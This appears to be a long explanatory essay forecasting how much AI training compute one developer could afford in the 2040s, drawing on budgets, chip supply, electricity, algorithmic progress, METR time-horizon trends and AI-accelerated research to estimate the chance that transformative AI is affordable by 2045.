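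Nesov doubts that anyone will pay $770 billion in 2030 unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once budgets stop rising, computing power would grow only through the 1.4-fold yearly improvement in price-performance. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. He is describing a world in which AI disappoints investors, which he doesn't particularly expect.

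His figure for 2026 has held up. In June that year, Epoch AI expected the Abilene site to reach the equivalent of about a million H100s in November, or roughly 10^21 FLOP/s. Growth over a longer period was slower, however. According to Epoch AI, the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months (2.5-fold a year) and their cost doubled every 13 months (1.9-fold a year), so computing power per dollar rose about 1.3-fold a year.

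Dean agreed with Nesov about the years to 2028 but expected a milder slowdown afterwards. In 2025 AI chips took up only 5 to 10 percent of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so AI chip output could grow by displacing other products. He estimated that for the next three years the area of AI chips would grow 1.65-fold a year, performance per unit of area 1.35-fold and the share used in one run 1.5-fold. The product is about 3.3-fold a year, close to Nesov's 3.55.

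AI chips can displace other products only until they have taken over the spare manufacturing capacity, and no training run can use more than all the chips in the world. Dean therefore assumed that, in the long term, chip production would grow 1.3-fold a year as companies built new factories, and performance per unit of chip area would grow 1.2-fold a year. With the share held constant, computing power would grow 1.56-fold a year.

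Part of the difference between the two estimates comes from profit margins. Nvidia makes a large profit on each chip, and competition or weaker demand could remove much of that profit. Nesov calculated that removing avoidable margins would cut the cost of a system by at most about 60 percent. At 1.4-fold growth a year, a cut that large would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward by 2.8 years.

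Nesov conceded more on budgets. The largest telecommunications projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could each invest about $80 billion a year. If the AI industry crashed and recovered similarly, the largest system of 2050 might cost $840 billion instead of $140 billion. Growth would then average about 1.55-fold a year, almost exactly Dean's figure, and the second 2,000-fold increase would come around 2045. Nesov expected bankruptcies in the early 2030s and a faster recovery from a lower base, so the average is a poor guide to growth in any particular year.

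Another participant asked why chips should keep improving if spending on them levels off, since each advance has required more research than the last. Nesov answered that price-performance has kept rising even as older sources of improvement ran out, and that it has always been hard to predict what would sustain the improvement. He conceded that if the improvement did stop, the slowdown would be worse than he had calculated. Growth could therefore fall below the 1.4-fold rate.

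### What these rates give for 2040 to 2050

The table applies both rates to a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028. The last row shows what Cotra's assumptions from 2020 give for the same years.

| Assumption | 2040 | 2045 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold a year, constant budgets (Nesov) | 3 × 10^30 | 1.5 × 10^31 | 8 × 10^31 |
| 1.56-fold a year, growing chip production (Dean) | 10^31 | 10^32 | 9 × 10^32 |
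| Cotra's prices and budgets | 5 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^32 |

A small difference in the yearly rate becomes a factor of about eleven by 2050. Cotra's figures fall between the other two in every column, although she expected steadier growth in budgets and slower growth in price-performance. The first two rows share a starting point, so an error there would affect both.

That starting point may be too high. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would be 53 times as large as GPT-6 Astra's and would come only two years later. The hardware for it is more plausible than the run itself. In Epoch AI's data, the computing power of the largest single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. If that growth continued, the largest site would match Nesov's 2028 system (about 15 million H100s) near the end of 2028.

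Known construction plans are for smaller systems. The largest site that Epoch could identify for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s. If the best system of 2028 were that size, the figures in the first two rows would fall by a factor of four, delaying each level by about four years at 1.4-fold annual growth and three at 1.56-fold. Developers could make up some of the difference by linking several sites, which was still uncommon in 2026.

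### Longer waits for larger projects

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in computing power would slow even if investors stayed enthusiastic. Nobody knows what return a thousandfold increase would bring, so investors prefer to pay for a smaller one and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next. Each step takes longer than the one before because larger projects require slower kinds of construction.

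| Developer's investment in computing | Main constraint | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About six months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
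| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had at least $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, and one analysis estimated that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Allowing for lengthening lead times, the analysis projected that it would take until about 2035.

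The slowdown Edelman and Ho described was hard to see by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in computing spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic, both faster than the 2.2-fold trend. Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data centre, had no computing power in February 2025, and Epoch expected it to have the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s by July 2026. Edelman and Ho had written that Hyperion would arrive in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch now expects a large part of it in 2028. However, Epoch's researchers found no planned site that would be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, which fits Edelman and Ho's argument.

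Lead times matter less for the 2040s than for the next few years. They lengthen only while projects get larger, so they would soon stop lengthening in Nesov's scenario, where the most expensive system always costs $140 billion. A single five-year delay would make the 2045 training run about five times smaller if computing power grows 1.4-fold a year, and about nine times smaller if it grows 1.56-fold. This loss is substantial, but smaller than the uncertainty about future spending.

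### Chips keep growing after the money slows

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of Nvidia chips. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Dean's estimates for chip area and performance together imply growth of 2.2-fold a year, so supply has grown slightly faster than he expected.

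According to Epoch AI, the shortages in 2025 were in advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Factories for the processors themselves were not the main limit. In June, Morgan (2026) wrote in *Chip Capacity Constraints Put A Governor On AI Spending Growth* that memory makers were running at full capacity and could add little more. Such shortages can hold back sales for several years, but they are weak evidence about 2045, because manufacturers could have built several generations of factories by then.

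Money became the more pressing problem within months. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis cut a forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips that it had updated only 11 days earlier. It lowered the figure for 2028 by 28 percent, to $758 billion, and the figure for 2030 by 40 percent, to $923 billion. According to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026), the main reasons were slower revenue growth at the leading developers in the third quarter and more reluctant lenders and investors, while a delay to 5.8 gigawatts of new American data centres mattered less.

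The revised forecast closely matches Nesov's account, with spending rising by 60 percent in 2027, 21 percent in 2028, 5 percent in 2029 and 16 percent in 2030. The largest buyers also have less room to increase investment from their own income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or run down their savings to keep increasing spending faster than income.

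The forecast for physical computing power was cut much less than the headline suggests. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast for the area of AI chips in 2030 by only 15 percent. SemiAnalysis still expects the area to grow by 80 percent in 2028 and 57 percent in 2029, even though it expects spending to hardly rise in 2029. It expects prices to fall, partly because memory is getting cheaper and partly because Nvidia will have to accept lower margins.

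On these figures, the chip area a dollar buys would grow about 1.5-fold in both 2028 and 2029, before any improvement in performance per unit of area. This is faster than Nesov's 1.4-fold rate, and it is the kind of one-off gain from shrinking margins that he and Dean discussed. Production would also grow faster in those two years than Dean's long-term rate of 1.3-fold, which would raise Dean's figures for the 2040s by less than a factor of two. However, SemiAnalysis also expects future chips to draw less power than it had previously assumed, and such chips may do less computation per unit of area. The forecast is also a weak guide to the decades after 2030, because its value for that year fell by 40 percent in 11 days.

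### Electricity and the limits of efficiency

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's computers drew 1.9 gigawatts, up from about 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that their computing power grew faster over those two years, about 17-fold, so computing power per watt improved about 1.34-fold a year.

If that rate continued, Nesov's 2028 system would need about 7 gigawatts. By 2045 the largest run would need about 15 gigawatts at 1.4-fold growth, or about 90 at 1.56-fold. The world generates an average of about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity, so neither is impossible for one run lasting a few months. But if the largest run used a tenth of all AI computing power, then at Dean's growth rate AI would draw about 900 gigawatts in 2045 and 2,000 in 2050, which is more than half of what the world generates today. Electricity is therefore a serious constraint on Dean's path and a mild one on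 Nesov's.

Requests for grid connections are not a reliable guide to how much companies will build. In the United States, large users of electricity have requested more than a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of connections, twice as much as in December 2025, but SemiAnalysis considers the vast majority of these projects highly speculative. Many have no financing and have ordered no equipment. AI data centres worldwide drew only tens of gigawatts in 2026.

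Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, nevertheless thinks that AI could be using power on the scale of a terawatt by 2040. In a podcast interview that 龙玥 summarizes in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, he predicted that more than half of the computing power added in 2040 would go into space, because people can build only so much generating capacity on land. He expects the share in 2030 to be below one percent. No one has yet shown that data centres in orbit would be cheaper, so his prediction is better evidence of how hard he thinks it will be to find power on the ground than of how much power will be available.

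Computing power per watt can't keep improving forever either. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how little energy conventional silicon chips could use for each operation. They considered the energy needed to switch transistors and move signals along wires, as well as the current that leaks away. Their central estimate was that such chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were at the time. If efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year, chips would reach that limit around 2041.

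After that, more computing would need proportionally more electricity unless a different kind of hardware replaced silicon. If the largest run grew 1.4-fold a year until 2041 and then only 1.1-fold a year, as budgets grew, it would reach about 10^31 FLOP in 2050 instead of 8 × 10^31. This may be too pessimistic, because chips could still become cheaper to make, and owners would keep them for longer once new ones were no more efficient. The 2050 column of the table is still less certain than the 2040 column, even if all the financial assumptions are right.

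### Whether AI could build the factories

Edelman and Ho say that robots might speed up construction and that AI might design projects better, but they call this very speculative. A commenter on Nesov's post expected chip production to limit growth from about 2028 unless AI greatly accelerated either research or factory construction.

Labour is only part of what makes factories slow to build. The most advanced chip-making equipment comes largely from one company, ASML in the Netherlands, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver it. Between 2010 and 2018, federal environmental reviews in the United States took about four and a half years on average. AI could prepare the documents faster, but it couldn't shorten a legally required consultation or make a court decide sooner. Construction is easier to speed up. Builders finished the first Colossus data centre in 122 days without robots, while a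 project of that size would normally take about two years. A government that treated computing power as a wartime priority could probably shorten the other stages too.

AI that could run the whole process, from mining and equipment to power stations and finished chips, would already be transformative by most definitions. It could make computing power grow explosively after transformative AI arrived, but it couldn't help the first developer afford to train it. Partial automation could help because it could come earlier. If it allowed chip production to grow 1.65-fold a year from 2035 instead of 1.3-fold, and the money and electricity were available, Dean's figure for 2045 would rise about tenfold, to 10^33 FLOP.

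## How better algorithms change the amount needed

Cotra's forecast has so far underestimated A, the gain from better algorithms, more than any other quantity in the inequality S × P × A ≥ R. She assumed that A would grow about 1.3-fold a year, but the growth measured later on language models was closer to threefold. The faster rate may not last into the 2040s, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also use computing power.

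### Measuring the gain

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by picking a fixed result and finding how much computation each year's methods need to match it. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for ImageNet, a standard test in which programs label photographs. They rebuilt six leading image models from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it matched the 2012 score of a model called AlexNet, and counted the FLOP used. The 2019 model needed about 1/44 as many as AlexNet. The requirement therefore halved about every 16 months over those seven years, or fell roughly 1.7-fold a year.

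There was a similar trend in optimization, a much older field. Between 1996 and 2017, the time the best commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimization problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months.

Cotra took her rate mainly from this study, as she explains in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, but she assumed slower progress. Her rate of 1.3-fold a year halves the computing power needed about every 32 months, twice as long as Hernandez and Brown had measured. She reasoned that they had looked at narrow problems with clear scores, which large groups of researchers could work on directly. Nobody could work directly on reducing the computing power needed to train a transformative model, because nobody had trained one. Reductions would have to come indirectly, when a method that made image or language models more efficient also happened to work for a transformative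 model. She also thought that halving the total might take separate advances in vision, language and the control of movement.

These were sensible reasons for caution, but Cotra had little evidence on how large the adjustment should be. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model and expected many readers to change her numbers.

### Why the rate depends on the task

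Matching AlexNet had become an easy task by 2019. Alexander says later research showed that progress can appear ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, because researchers soon run out of simple improvements on easy tasks. He thinks Cotra's main source therefore underestimated the rate of progress for the most advanced models, and her adjustment lowered the estimate further.

The savings from better algorithms also depend on the size of the training run. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the initial training of language models became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale but 2.5 times at the largest scale. Some methods save little in a small run but a lot in a large one. However, the same paper reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model by current standards, fell 700-fold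 between 2019 and 2026, which is also about 2.5-fold a year, so the difference between scales isn't clear-cut.

Estimates differ even more in what they include. Anson Ho and colleagues estimate progress in the initial training at about threefold a year. Developers then improve the trained model, for example by teaching it to use tools or to reason for longer before it answers. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Anthropic informally estimated that such improvements contributed another threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Ho of tenfold a year for the whole process.

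Over six years, a threefold improvement a year compounds to about 700-fold, and a tenfold improvement to a millionfold. At the tenfold rate, GPT-6 Astra's training run would be equivalent to about 9 × 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, instead of 7 × 10^29 at the threefold rate. The tenfold rate probably overstates the saving, because many of the later improvements move part of the computation from training to inference, so the model does more computation each time someone uses it.

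The inequality requires the efficiency gain for a transformative model, which no one can measure until such a model exists. The most common working figure is threefold a year, but it describes the fall in the computing power developers need to reproduce results they already have.

### Crox's comparison

In 2025 John Crox compared Epoch AI's data with Cotra's forecast and with Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model, which added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. Both forecasts assumed algorithmic progress of about 1.3-fold a year. The table shows the figures Astral Codex Ten gives from this comparison, alongside Cotra's long-run assumptions about money and hardware.

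| Yearly growth | Cotra, long run | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.4-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra's figure of 1.9 is the product of 1.4-fold growth in spending and 1.3-fold growth in FLOP per dollar. Training runs had also been getting longer, a third factor in Crox's comparison that she and Davidson left out. Effective compute takes about 2.6 years to rise tenfold on Cotra's figures and just under one year on Epoch's.

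Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth in effective compute, but Cotra's factors multiply to only about 2.4. He probably took the wrong number from the table, since 3.6 is also his figure for physical compute in Epoch's data. The error makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

By these yearly rates, algorithms account for a little over half of the shortfall in Cotra's projection, and physical compute accounts for the rest. By 2026, however, almost all of the error was in algorithms. Her projection of physical compute was close to correct because it had allowed for a fast rise in spending until 2025, but algorithms had improved threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold, a difference of about 150-fold over six years.

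### If computing power grows more slowly

Growth in physical computing power could fall to around 1.4-fold or 1.56-fold a year after 2028. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that algorithmic progress would slow too, although forecasters often assume it would continue at its old pace.

They measure capability by Y, METR's time horizon for tasks that models complete half the time. Let C be training compute, E the compute used for experiments, and A the efficiency of algorithms. The model has two equations:

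Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. The second, from the economics of innovation, describes how fast algorithms improve. More experiments speed up improvement, to a degree set by λ. If β is positive, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. The result follows in four steps, in which "growth rate" means the logarithm of the yearly factor.

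1. Suppose that a one percent rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ percent. The growth rate of Y is then γ times the sum of the growth rates of C and A.
2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiments grow steadily, this ratio settles at a constant value. If A fell behind, the ratio would rise and A would speed up, and if A got ahead the reverse would happen. The ratio is constant only when A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
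3. If developers divide their computing power between training and experiments in fixed proportions, C and E grow at the same rate, g. The growth rate of Y is then γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.
4. Time horizons and computing power both grew at roughly steady rates between 2019 and 2025, which implies that γ was constant. If it stays constant, halving g also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, if computing power triples each year, algorithms become about 2.8 times as efficient each year and the time horizon doubles every eight and a half months. At half that growth rate, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each rise about 1.7-fold a year, and the time horizon doubles every 17 months.

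Nesov expects computing power to grow 1.4-fold a year once budgets stop rising. At that pace, algorithmic progress would also slow to about 1.4-fold a year. Cotra's rate, though badly wrong for the 2020s, would then be nearly right for the 2040s.

### Testing the model

The reasoning depends on γ being constant. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family used the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, all with the same slope.

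The researchers estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They tested the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which is an inefficient way to use more compute. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95 percent.

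This supports the first equation but hardly tests the second, because the algorithms within a family were the same, so the comparison could not show whether more experiments produce better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the comparison as decisive either, since it covers only two families and some of the flattening remained after the correction.

Their data also yield a central estimate of 3.5-fold algorithmic progress a year, including improvements made after initial training. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the close match with Ho's earlier 3-fold estimate may be luck.

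One forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computing up to 2030 and assumes that growth then continues at the slower rate of 2029 to 2030. On these assumptions, models would complete tasks that take a person a month, with 50 percent reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

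If the number of human researchers also matters and keeps growing, halving the growth of computing power slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. If the flattening is real, the delays get much longer, and AI would become able to do week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

### METR's faster doubling

The time horizon has grown much faster than this model predicts. METR originally found that it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. When METR (2026) revised its tasks, the long-run figure was unchanged at 196 days. But *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) had already noted a shorter doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

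A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. In the OpenAI data that Whitfill and colleagues used, computing power and the time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so tenfold growth in the time horizon should have required roughly tenfold growth in computing power. OpenAI's total computing power grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At the new pace, the time horizon would rise from the 27 hours that METR reported in November to a month of working time (about 170 hours) in the second half of 2027, well before even the 2029 date that assumed no slowdown.

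Measurement error probably doesn't explain the acceleration. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

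Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed this easy stretch by early 2025, so it can't explain the fast progress in 2026. But it casts doubt on whether growth before then was really steady, which is the basis for Whitfill and colleagues' claim that γ is constant.

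A more likely explanation is a change in what developers train for. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can reward correct ones at enormous scale. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks. The same computing power may have produced unusually fast progress in these subjects and less elsewhere.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their companies. At 80 percent reliability, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those that AI managed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The time horizon for OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If Naam is right, the 3.6-month doubling is real but applies to work that is unusually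 easy to specify and check. A compute slowdown could still delay broader abilities in the way Whitfill and colleagues describe.

### AI that improves algorithms

AI may also be doing some of the research. In the second equation, only experiments improve algorithms, so a million AI researchers would make no difference without more chips to experiment on. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed amount of hardware. They say their forecasts hold only until such a process begins, if it ever does.

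METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for signs that AI R&D was accelerating, and published their conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that they were confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year.

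Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company defines this as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

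A small experiment supports the idea that better models speed up this kind of work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same fine-tuning program, which gives a model extra training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot on one task, and a program's running time is much easier to measure than the value of a new research idea.

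Davidson, whose 2023 model Crox had examined, considers the Anthropic assessment strong evidence against the view that computing power limits everything. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he argues that progress roughly doubled when research labour sped up, even though the growth of computing power did not speed up, a result the second equation does not allow for. But he thinks a shortage of computing power could slow research later, and that some better algorithms may appear only when developers can do larger training runs.

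Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. A developer whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic did so, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling progress takes about three and a half times as much labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles.

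Davidson and Tadepalli disagree partly about how fast Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew. METR's finding about training compute does not settle this, because final training runs are usually a small part of what a developer spends on research.

Even if AI does much of the research, the process may not sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback would have to be, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about seven points, and that tripling research effort roughly triples the efficiency of algorithms. The loop therefore sustains itself if a seven-point gain is enough to triple research effort, which requires each point to increase effort by about 15 percent. From the productivity gains that engineers report, they estimate that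 each point increases effort by about 9 percent. Seven points would then less than double research effort, and without more people or chips, each round of improvement would be smaller than the last.

They expect the 9 percent to rise, and they published in September 2026, before METR's assessment. A self-sustaining acceleration might also be short. Some improvements have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI researchers also need chips to run on, and OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If the supply of chips grows more slowly, so will the supply of AI researchers, unless better algorithms let each of them run on less computing power.

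### How far the requirement could fall by 2045

Computing power in the 2040s matters mainly if this feedback is weak or if people hold it back, so the middle of the three cases below is the most useful. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year until 2028 and then improve more slowly as growth in computing power slows, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. The last column applies each gain to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

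| Yearly progress since 2020 | Gain by 2045 | Training requirement in 2045 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold throughout | 700-fold | 4 × 10^31 |
| 3-fold until 2028, then 1.4-fold | 2 million-fold | 1.5 × 10^28 |
| 3-fold throughout | 850 billion-fold | 4 × 10^22 |

The last row is hard to believe because it implies that developers could train a transformative model with less computation than GPT-3 took, and with less than a twentieth of Carlsmith's central estimate of what a human brain performs by age 32. Either progress at that rate would have to end well before 2045, or Cotra's starting figure was much too high.

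The middle row could be too low or too high by a factor of several hundred, depending mostly on how soon and how much progress slows after 2028. Developers could try to sustain progress by moving chips from training to experiments, but experiments already take most of their research computing, so they have few chips left to move.

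## Comparing the need with the supply

If computing power and algorithms both keep improving after 2028, but much more slowly than in the 2020s, a single developer in 2045 could probably afford enough training compute for transformative AI. The chance is about 89 percent using Barnett's estimate of the requirement, and falls to 83 percent if the largest training run of 2028 is not enough.

### From a gap to a probability

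The gap is the difference, in orders of magnitude, between the training requirement and the effective compute of the largest run that one actor can afford:

gap = log10(R) − log10(S × P × A)

If the requirement is 10^32 FLOP and the largest training run provides the equivalent of 10^30, the gap is two orders of magnitude. Supply is sufficient once the gap reaches zero. Both figures have to assume the algorithms of the same year, or the calculation counts some algorithmic progress twice or not at all.

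The gap between the compute needed and the compute available would shrink by about one order of magnitude a year if effective compute kept growing at the recent rate in Epoch AI's data. If a slowdown reduced growth to roughly 1.9-fold a year, the gap would shrink by only about a quarter of an order of magnitude a year.

Nobody knows either quantity exactly, so a forecaster gives each one a probability distribution. A computer can then draw a requirement and a supply at random many thousands of times and count how often the supply is at least as large. If the logarithms of both quantities follow bell curves and are independent, a formula gives the same answer:

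chance = Φ((s − r) / √(σs² + σr²))

Here s and r are the central estimates of the logarithms of supply and requirement, σs and σr are their standard deviations, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. When the central estimates are equal, the chance is 50 percent.

### An example for 2045

The supply in this example comes from *Slowdown After 2028*. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, followed by 17 years of 1.4-fold annual growth, gives 1.5 × 10^31 FLOP in 2045, or about 10^31.18. Barnett's distribution for the requirement is centred on 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If the supply is treated as certain and algorithms never improve after 2023, the probability that the supply meets the requirement is Φ((31.18 − 32) / 3), or 39 percent.

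Algorithmic progress changes the answer a great deal. In the middle case below, algorithms improve threefold a year until 2028 and then slow in the same proportion as computing power. Computing power's annual growth factor falls from 3.55 to 1.4, and the logarithm of 1.4 is 0.266 times that of 3.55. Algorithms therefore improve by a factor of 3^0.266, or 1.34, a year after 2028.

| Algorithmic progress after 2023 | 2045 run in 2023 terms (FLOP) | Central gap | Chance that it is enough | Chance if the 2028 run was not enough |
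|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 × 10^31 | 0.8 | 39% | 30% |
| 3-fold a year to 2028, then 1.34-fold | 5 × 10^35 | −3.7 | 89% | 83% |
| 3-fold a year throughout | 5 × 10^41 | −9.7 | over 99% | over 99% |

The last column gives the chance for 2045 if the 2028 run turns out not to be enough. In the middle case, the 2028 run is equivalent to 1.2 × 10^31 FLOP in 2023 terms, which has a 38 percent chance of being enough under Barnett's distribution. If it isn't enough, every requirement below that level is ruled out, leaving the other 62 percent of the distribution. The chance for 2045 then falls from 89.3 percent to (89.3 − 38.0) / 62.0, or about 83 percent.

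This update is valid only if the 2028 run falls short for lack of computing power. If the developer lacked something else, or if the model was good enough but not widely used, the failure would be little evidence of how much computing power is required. The top row should be read more as a lower bound than as a forecast, because algorithms have already improved since 2023.

The 89 percent chance in the middle row changes fairly little under other assumptions. The table treats supply as certain. If the logarithm of effective compute in 2045 instead had a standard deviation of two, the chance would fall to 85 percent. It would also fall to about 85 percent if the 2028 run were only a quarter as large. Dean's faster growth in chip production would raise it to 93 percent, even with no extra gain in algorithms.

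A later slowdown in algorithmic progress would also raise the chance. One commenter on Nesov's post guessed, with low confidence, that if developers stopped adding both chips and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, because developers would learn to use what they had more efficiently. If threefold progress lasted until 2031, the chance for 2045 would be 94 percent.

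The choice of distribution matters more. If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020 to 2028 and 1.34-fold a year afterwards, the 2045 run is equivalent to about 1.4 × 10^37 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That exceeds the medians of Cotra's lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors, to which she gave 65 percent of the total weight. It is a seventh of the long-horizon median and a far smaller fraction of the evolution median. Cotra thought very large requirements were much more likely than a bell curve around 10^32 allows, so under her distribution the chance that the same supply is enough is closer to two-thirds.

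The chance for 2045 also depends on how many earlier runs have failed. If the largest run of 2040 wasn't enough either, the middle row's figure drops to about 50 percent, because only the high end of Barnett's distribution would be left and five years of slow growth would cover about half of it.

### Research that speeds itself up

The example assumes that AI's abilities don't affect how fast computing power grows and algorithms improve. Tom Davidson dropped that assumption in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), which built on Cotra's approach. In his model, AI that can do part of the research helps close the rest of the gap.

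The effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI could do, weighted by their economic value in 2020. A task counts if organizations could profitably adapt to using AI for it within a year. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe the resulting feedback loop. More automation has more economic impact, which attracts investment. It also speeds up hardware research, which makes computing cheaper. In the inequality, these effects raise S and P, and automated research on algorithms raises A. The next training run then uses more effective compute, and the resulting model can do more tasks.

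Davidson's main interest was how quickly AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. According to Open Philanthropy, his best guess was that the second level would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. His model's median time for that increase was three years. At Cotra's long-run growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, it would take more than ten.

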